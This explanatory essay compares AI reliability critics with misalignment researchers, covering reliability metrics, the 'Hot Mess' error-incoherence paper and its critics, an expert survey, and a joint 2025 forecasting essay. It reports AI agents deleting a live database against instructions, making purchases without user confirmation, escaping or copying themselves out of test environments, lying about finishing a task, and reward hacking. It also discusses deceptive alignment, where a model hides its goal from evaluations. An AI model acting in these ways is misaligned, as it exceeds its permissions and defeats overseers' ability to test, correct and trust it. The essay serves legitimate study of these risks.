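# Common ground between critics of AI reliability and researchers of AI misalignment

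## Who are the two groups, and what does each think is wrong with AI?

Two loose groups of researchers and writers consider today's artificial intelligence dangerous, for different reasons. Reliability critics worry most that a system that does most things well will occasionally, without warning, do something badly wrong. The best known of them are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Misalignment researchers worry more that a capable system may pursue a goal that nobody intended. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

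Both diagnoses are easiest to see in an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps, for example by using software tools. Suppose someone tells an agent to book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient hour but would not send the customer to London, as an AI agent might. The AI agent can also get lost on the airline's website for no discoverable reason, even though it handled the same request correctly the day before. The example is adapted from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written jointly by members of both groups, who thought agents might still fail in this way in 2029.

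The usual example of misalignment is a boat-racing video game. Developers trained an agent to score points, expecting it to race around the course to earn them. Instead, the agent learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never reached the finish line. It did very well at what the training rewarded, so the fault was in the reward, which did not match what the developers wanted.

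### Reliability, misalignment and ability

Reliability here means how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does what it is asked, and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this four-part definition from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. A consistent system behaves the same way across repeated runs. A robust system performs steadily when conditions change slightly, such as when a user rewords a request or a database returns its columns in another order. A predictable system reports confidence that matches its results, so it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The fourth part is safety, in the narrow engineering sense of limiting the damage when something fails.

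The measure of consistency shows what an average hides. The researchers run each of T tasks several times, note the share of runs p in which the agent succeeds, and compute

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

If one agent always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, every p is 1 or 0 and C is 1. If another agent has an even chance on every task, every p is 0.5 and C is 0. An ordinary benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) gives both agents 50%, but a user can plan around only the first agent's failures, because they always occur on the same tasks. A high C doesn't mean that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

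Rabanser and colleagues measure damage separately, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of the overall reliability score because, with averaging, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their real-world cases include Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation.

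Despite these problems, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can do very difficult work. In November 2026, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), part of a weekly review of AI news, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon among the new releases, and described Fable as a tool for the hardest and most complex tasks. In the same month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dated from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. Rabanser and colleagues published in February 2026, so their measurements do not cover these models, and the gap between capability and reliability may have narrowed since. But a proof checker catches every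 wrong step before it does any harm, which an airline's booking page does not do, so a model can excel at work that is easy to check and still be unfit to act unchecked.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse and accidents. Misalignment, unlike misuse, does not require a person with bad intentions. In an accident something malfunctions, whereas a misaligned system works as its designers built it or as its user commanded, but the design or command left out part of what the person meant.

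The two groups' expectations differ most over strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. The Asterisk article describes "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people.

### What the reliability critics think is wrong

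In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), Marcus argued that present and near-future machines are "too unreliable", not too smart, and that people are giving them too much power over the world anyway. He blames the design of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current agents. These models are probabilistic at their core, so they are often spectacularly right but at other times bafflingly wrong, and there is no way to know in advance which it will be. Marcus contrasts them with older, deterministic software such as search engines and route planners, which follow instructions and have never unexpectedly broken into a website.

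This contrast supports Marcus's argument less than he wants, because a route planner cannot break into a website. Its clean record may be due as much to its narrow job as to its determinism. Marcus also lists recommendation engines as harmless, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people blame social media's recommendation algorithms for a range of social problems.

Marcus wrote, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually human extinction. His estimate is low because humans live all over the planet, differ from one another and are resilient. He thinks that if machines tried to take over, people would fight back and take casualties, but some would survive. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus added that even given a hostile motive and superintelligence,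 someone still has to explain how the two together lead to the death of every person, and that he had never seen anybody do this well.

He does fear catastrophe short of extinction, such as an AI-designed pathogen, a war started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, or an attack that destroys critical infrastructure. In October 2026 he predicted deaths and told Fox Business that neither industry self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would be enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

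Marcus also talks about alignment, which can make him sound like a misalignment researcher. "You can't really align them," he said of language models in December 2025, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. His example was that models hallucinate, or make things up, even when developers instruct them not to. A misalignment researcher would be at least as worried about a system that perfectly followed a bad instruction.

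Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on society than on the technology itself. By calling AI a normal technology, they mean that people can keep it under control as a tool and that its effects will arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term does not mean that AI is trivial. Five months after their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* because readers had misread it. They wrote that a long causal chain connects a gain in capability to an effect on society, and that both benefits and risks appear when a system is deployed, not when it is developed. Institutions therefore have many places to intervene.

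Their favourite evidence is a tool from the company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this slow adoption wherever errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars needed a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing was too dangerous. They call this the capability-reliability gap.

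They expect the most important harms to come from how people and organisations use AI: inequality, surveillance, the concentration of power and the decline of the free press. They see unreliable machines as one problem among several, and mostly one that regulators and engineers already know how to handle.

### What the misalignment researchers think is wrong

Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, stated the misalignment argument almost mathematically in a short 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the other n − k to extreme values while searching for the best score, because the objective doesn't constrain them. If people care about one of those variables, the "best" solution may be terrible. For example, a delivery scheduler that is scored only on speed but also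 sets drivers' rest breaks will tend to cut the breaks towards zero. This requires no malice, and a more powerful optimiser will do it more thoroughly.

Misalignment researchers describe two further problems that could turn a nuisance into a catastrophe. The first is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals share some useful sub-goals, above all staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that nobody can switch off is more likely to finish its task, whatever the task is. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. If that can happen, good test results are not good evidence that a system is safe. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Russell and others, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It warned that people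 could lose control of autonomous systems with undesirable goals.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The resulting models would be able to do most of what the normal-technology view assumes no AI can do. The group agrees that safeguards outside the model help with weaker systems, but it thinks alignment is essential for strong AGI because it expects the other safeguards to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

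Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the argument leaves out how organisations adopt technology. If a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone put such a system in charge of anything important. They treat deception as a serious engineering problem and think that AI will help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That estimate was due to uncertainty about the orbit, which further measurement resolved.

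The AI Futures Project replies that this filter works only if everybody is careful. Hospitals are careful when they buy a sepsis tool, but the project argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution's approval. The study is good evidence that people can adopt AI faster than institutions approve it, but weaker evidence that they will hand over control, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still makes the decision. The project's stronger example is the AI laboratories, which face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their newest models immediately.

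The examples reflect a disagreement about which of two steps to prevent: more capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of control. Misalignment researchers doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that such systems would use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI systems from gaining that power, because they doubt that anyone can guarantee good behaviour from a powerful system.

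### Disagreements inside each group

The reliability critics disagree sharply about policy. Marcus wants a boycott and a pause until developers can make the systems trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that keeping AI under control does not require "drastic policy interventions". They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting who may build or hold powerful AI, because it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with surprises. The two sides differ because Marcus thinks the core of the technology is defective, so more of it would be worse, while Narayanan and Kapoor think harm begins at deployment, which makes the speed of development much less important.

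Misalignment researchers give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, a figure that Field (2025) cites in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years, while Yampolskiy's covers any existential catastrophe and has no time limit, so the different time frames may explain some of the gap.

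People who share the fear also act on it differently. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, saying that Anthropic was trying its best. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. Marcus quoted Hubinger's statement as a reason for the boycott but rejected the estimate in it.

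### What a survey of experts found

Severin Field tried to find out whether the wider profession has similar divisions. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also reported how well they knew certain technical concepts and when, if ever, they thought people should build AGI.

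The answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and gave more weight to catastrophic risk.

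| Statement | All who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

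The 77% in the last row, the survey's best-known result, shows less common ground than it seems to. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated, at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can easily think that specialists should worry about a danger and that the public hears too much about it.

Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, explaining about 5% of the variation), and the causation could just as well run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature on it.

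The survey's sample limits these findings. Only about 9% of respondents, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came through the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not reply, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

The clusters also don't match up neatly with reliability critics and misalignment researchers. None of the nine statements concerned reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, fit fairly well in the "controllable tool" cluster, though they would want far more than an off switch. Marcus fits neither cluster. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, which aligns him with the tool cluster, but he also calls them reckless and difficult to control and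 thinks the risk of catastrophe is real.

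## Can a failure be classed as unreliability or as a wrong goal?

Reliability critics expect AI systems to fail erratically, while misalignment researchers fear that capable ones will fail by pursuing the wrong goal. If the two groups could tell which kind of failure they were looking at, they could count how often each occurs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which began in Anthropic's fellowship programme in summer 2025, tries to measure the difference. Its method shows whether a system fails in the same way every time, which is useful but doesn't settle whether the system has a wrong goal.

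### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The researchers give a model the same task many times. Its answers vary because language models choose their words partly at random. They then work out the model's average behaviour and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average behaviour and the right answer, so it captures mistakes that the model keeps making. Variance captures how widely the individual runs scatter around the average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to a model that they retrain many times, whereas Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and repeat the question. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

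error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its average behaviour is right and all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs, its error on that task is 1 − p, its bias squared is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Agent A fails the same two tasks every time and always passes the other eight. Agent B fails each task at random, 20% of the time.

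| Average over ten tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct after a majority vote of five runs | 80% | about 94% |

The Princeton consistency measure would also distinguish the two agents (A scores 1 and B scores 0.36). The last row shows the practical effect of this difference. If each agent does every task five times and the user takes the majority answer, B is right whenever at least three of the five runs are right, which happens about 94% of the time. A does not improve, because when it fails a task, it makes the same mistake in all five runs. For pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent that has failed a task would pass it on another try.

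Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect with real questions. They collected 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance but didn't change the bias. Voting only works, though, if someone can compare the answers before acting on one, so it can't help after an agent has deleted a database, even if four other runs would have left the database alone.

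### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. These were strong models in mid-2025 but are well behind the best models of late 2026. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and tried to fix 500 real software problems, with automatic tests checking the code. They also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objective. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question.

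On every kind of task, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time. They picked this case for its high variance.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the size of these models increased. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns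 to pursue it reliably.

Their other evidence on intelligence is a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors, first published in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, or roughly how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds, they disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have judged clever behaviour incoherent only because it was harder to understand.

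Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown.

Hägele and colleagues still worry about goals that developers train for by mistake. They split bias again, into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The boat that circled for points instead of racing is an example of the second gap. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no meaningful gap of this second kind, since each had a well-defined target. Where developers have specified the objective badly, they worry that the second gap will come to make up most of the error, because the rest shrinks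 towards zero as models improve. Their experiments therefore barely test the problem that worries Russell, and they recommend relatively more research on it.

### The dispute over the paper

Most of the published criticism appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many misalignment researchers write. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected first to the word "incoherence", which the paper's original version used without the prefix "error-". In ordinary English "incoherent" means confused, but a model can be almost perfectly incoherent in the technical sense and hardly ever go wrong. If an agent fails at random once in 1,000 tries, its error-incoherence is 0.999, which is higher than agent B's, though B fails 200 times as often. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

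One of the authors agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract on the conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy, but defended the paper. He thought a model whose few errors were nearly all variance would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained for would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. This is a fair answer for harms that take weeks of steady work, but it is less reassuring when a single action could do the harm.

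The two also disagreed about model size. RobertM thought that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that greater intelligence clearly went with greater error-incoherence in two of the three settings. But those two settings are the survey and the very small models, and the results for real language models are mixed. The paper is therefore not a reliable basis for a claim about size in either direction. The revised abstract acknowledges that the effect depends on the experiment, but still reports that larger models were more incoherent in several settings.

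The finding about the length of reasoning is stronger, but models reason for longer on harder questions, so the difficulty might be what makes their errors scatter. Harder tasks don't necessarily make slips a larger share of the error, though one commenter thought the result was trivial because harder tasks bring more slips. If all the tasks in a pass-or-fail test are equally hard, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it drops from 0.8 to 0.4 when harder tasks cut the pass rate from 80% to 40%. Hard tasks can also produce the same mistake every time.

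To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This comparison helps, but the question itself could still explain the difference. A short argument may make only one or two of the four options look right, whereas a long one can make a case for any of them, whichever model is reasoning. A model may also reason for longer in the runs where it is already unsure. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That result fits these explanations better than the idea that long reasoning causes erratic errors.

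The authors also gave a theoretical reason to expect erratic failure. A language model produces one step after another, and almost none of the possible ways of doing so make steady progress towards a fixed goal, so developers have to train models to do this. RobertM answered, by quoting a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. AI companies are also working hard to build systems that can carry out long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison with English but thought RobertM was confusing making fewer errors with making consistent ones. In his view, the companies train models to make fewer errors but put no meaningful pressure on whether the remaining errors are consistent. He expects measurements on today's models to predict those errors better than thought experiments do. RobertM thinks the experiment with small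 models gives almost no evidence about superintelligence, because those models missed the target through lack of ability.

Deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well during testing, divides the two sides most sharply. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein argued that erratic failure is less likely to come as a surprise, because developers will see it at every stage. RobertM complained that the 2026 paper basically excludes deceptive systems by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. He is right about the definition, but researchers can only compute bias from behaviour they observe. If a system hides its goal throughout the tests, the goal adds nothing to the measured bias, and ordinary slips may account for all of the measured error. RobertM similarly wrote that deceptive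 systems would look "incoherent" but friendly under measurement.

David Johnston, a commenter on RobertM's post, gave the best defence of the paper's relevance. He argued that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should be able to work out the best way to reach that goal, and should take it every time. If powerful models fail erratically, that is some evidence that they are not such systems. He still called the paper's results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

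### Consistent errors without a wrong goal, and the reverse

A system can make the same error every time because the task is too hard for it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, treats consistent failure as a sign of missing ability and mixed results as a sign of unreliability. It examines 515 pairings of a model with a task in which the model passed on some runs and failed on others, so neither the model nor the task could explain the difference. By that standard, agent A's two tasks are beyond its ability. Hägele and colleagues put consistent failure at the end of their scale that they liken to classic misalignment, and A's scores fit that reading too.

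Sometimes a model fails because of a flaw in the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand how the question is worded. A model may fail it because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show the relevant competence. False information can also make an agent fail when its goal is what its user wanted. If its calendar is set to the wrong time zone, it will book every meeting at the wrong hour.

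An inconsistent agent can also have a goal, including one that nobody intended. A burglar who gets through one lock in five is still trying to get in. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best way to reach a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random can't be beaten in the long run, yet that player's moves would show high variance.

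The problem is clearest when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself out of its test environment in 5% of runs and behaves perfectly in the rest. Its error is 0.05, its bias squared is 0.0025 and its variance is 0.0475, so its error-incoherence is 0.95. By this measure it is more of a hot mess than agent B. Yet the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs is over 99%, and every attempt could be skilful and have the same goal.

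An agent can also do harm without being very consistent. In a reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter observed that people are far less coherent than amoebas, in the survey's sense, yet routinely kill them with soap and bleach. Another suggested that arguments about AI risk should replace "intelligence" with intelligence multiplied by coherence. The commenter argued that developers are selecting for this combined quantity, because erratic systems will struggle to compete in the market. Sohl-Dickstein's essay had allowed that raw ability might grow faster than coherence falls. An agent that applies half of its 10 units of ability to its goal uses 5 units, while one that applies nine tenths of its 2 units uses only 1.8.

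To find out whether a goal caused a failure, researchers have to examine how the agent came to fail or rerun the task under different conditions. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes a way to do the rerun. If the agent lost track of an instruction it read much earlier, repeating the instruction just before the decision should prevent the failure. If it never looked for a fact that was one query away, inviting it to ask for more information should help. If the agent does harm despite both remedies, the post attributes the harm to the agent's values, though some of these failures could still come from a lack of ability. The post predicts that few failures would remain after both remedies, but it reports no results.

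The other approach is to read the transcripts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, classifies more than 3,600 failures. It distinguishes agents that don't recognise they have gone wrong from agents that know their output is bad and submit it anyway. A language model sorted the failures, and its verdicts barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement). Consistent verdicts can still be biased, so the researchers also checked random samples by hand and refined the categories until they found no systematic disagreement. But an agent that knowingly submits bad work may only have run out of time, so this category doesn't by itself show a wrong goal.

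Real incidents are harder to classify than failures on a benchmark. Thirty runs of the same question are enough to estimate a variance, but when an agent breaks out of its test environment, as some did in 2026, investigators may have only one run to study. Unless the developer can rerun the agent under the same conditions, they can't tell whether the agent fails this way consistently.

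## What have the two groups agreed to in writing?

Members of the two groups have put their agreement in writing at least twice. In May 2023 Gary Marcus compared his concerns with those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Marcus and Hinton mostly listed worries, but the joint essay contains forecasts, some of which events have already tested.

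### Marcus and Hinton in 2023

Marcus and Hinton were known for not getting along, but Marcus thanked Hinton for speaking up about AI risk after leaving Google. A few days later, the *Daily Mail* asked Marcus what Hinton's departure meant. Marcus drafted a comment stressing how far the two had converged and sent it to Hinton, who replied. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus concluded that they still differed on technical details but agreed that AI posed serious risks in both the short and long term, and that independent scientists needed a say.

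Hinton had told the *New York Times* that false photos and text would flood the internet, that it was hard to stop bad actors from misusing AI, and that future systems could threaten humanity because they often learn unexpected behaviour from their data. "I agree with every word," Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. They also proposed similar remedies. Marcus had just called for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI. Hinton wanted leading scientists to collaborate on controlling the technology, and thought companies shouldn't scale it up further until they knew whether they could control it.

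Marcus and Hinton disagreed about the science. Marcus thinks AI needs symbols, the explicit variables and rules of ordinary computer programs, and Hinton does not. Unlike Marcus, Hinton thinks neural networks understand the world. Marcus also guessed that Hinton expected AGI sooner than Marcus did.

Marcus and Hinton both worried about unpredictable machines, but probably not the same kind, since Marcus usually means erratic machines and Hinton feared clever ones. That same week, Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton warning that AI systems that can't pull levers themselves could still get people to pull them, which would take a great deal of competence. A month later, Marcus said he was not personally very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Taipei Times, 2023). He was more worried that people were building systems they couldn't control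 very well.

### How the joint essay came about

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* appeared twelve days apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected change over decades.

That July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop. Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. For two days they looked for near-term disagreements that people on each side held strongly, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought together a larger group and wrote a first draft, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result on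 12 November 2025 under the names of Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland.

Only two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in a section of their guide why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. The joint essay doesn't contradict this, because it offers no compromise. Its five authors hold incompatible theories that happen to predict much the same thing for the next few years.

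### What they forecast together

Five of the eleven points are forecasts. The first two distinguish the period before strong AGI from the period after it. Before strong AGI, all five authors expect AI to be a normal technology. They expect that workers will usually be able to move to another task when AI takes over one, and that when AI automates part of AI research, some other part will limit overall progress. They therefore expect research to speed up, but not dramatically.

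The two groups agree, though, that nothing would be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Such a system would by definition be better than people at moving to whatever work was left. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed in that case, but they don't expect strong AGI that soon. They think it depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, so nobody can build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models. In their view, it would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, and that AI might stop being normal somewhat before then.

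The agreement on these two points is partly a matter of definition, since hardly anyone would call a world normal if machines did everything better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor's concession is more informative because in it they name a result that would count against their view.

In the third forecast, all five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are said to measure. A model could therefore get top marks for fixing software bugs and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Both researchers expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agrees there is a gap between scores and usefulness but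 thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of AI research skill as important evidence.

Fourth, the authors expected AI to keep failing at everyday tasks such as filing taxes, scheduling meetings and booking flights. They blamed the long tail of rare errors, which good average performance can hide. None of them would be very surprised if this were still true at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. All five also predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that early 2029 would look basically like late 2025, and that AI would not by then be able to discover new science independently.

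The two groups agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They disagreed about how much more important it could become, since the *AI 2027* team expects something more important than any earlier technology to follow very quickly.

Much of this was easy to agree on because the authors worded it vaguely. They thought saturated benchmarks were "possible", and they wouldn't be surprised by a botched flight booking. Two people can agree that an event is possible even if one gives it a 10% chance and the other 90%. The predictions about strong AGI, new science and what the world will look like in 2029 are firmer, so they are the best ones to check.

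### What they want done

The other six points are mostly about policy.

| What all five accept | Where they differ |
|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the last or only defence | The *AI 2027* team thinks solving it is extremely important for strong AGI; Narayanan and Kapoor find it helpful, alongside other controls |
| AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | The *AI 2027* team might hand over some responsibilities later, after rigorous evidence that the systems are safe |
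| Developers should disclose their safety measures and independent auditors should check their systems | No difference stated |
| Governments need their own experts to follow AI | No difference stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No difference stated |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | The *AI 2027* team expects that self-improving AI could cause an explosion of capability; Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent it |

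The authors chose policies that they thought sensible in any future, so neither side has to persuade the other about superintelligence first. Disclosure, for example, helps institutions find and fix ordinary failures if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If the *AI 2027* team is right, it gives the outside world some warning before a laboratory automates its own research.

The point about alignment is harder to interpret because the authors define alignment as training AI to behave in line with people's "values and expectations". An agent that books a flight to London instead of Paris fails to meet expectations without having a wrong goal, so under this definition both groups can call alignment unsolved while thinking of different failures. In a footnote about the flight, the authors imagine an agent that fails to book it and then lies about having finished, which combines both kinds of failure.

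Both groups conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, see this as a sensible precaution that fits their existing advice. The *AI 2027* team thinks it can only hold off the danger until strong AGI arrives.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

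The benchmark forecast looks accurate so far. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that by April 2026 models had started to saturate most major benchmarks and were close to saturating many of the replacements. They also found some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what the scores mean. Software maintainers would reject many of the bug fixes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

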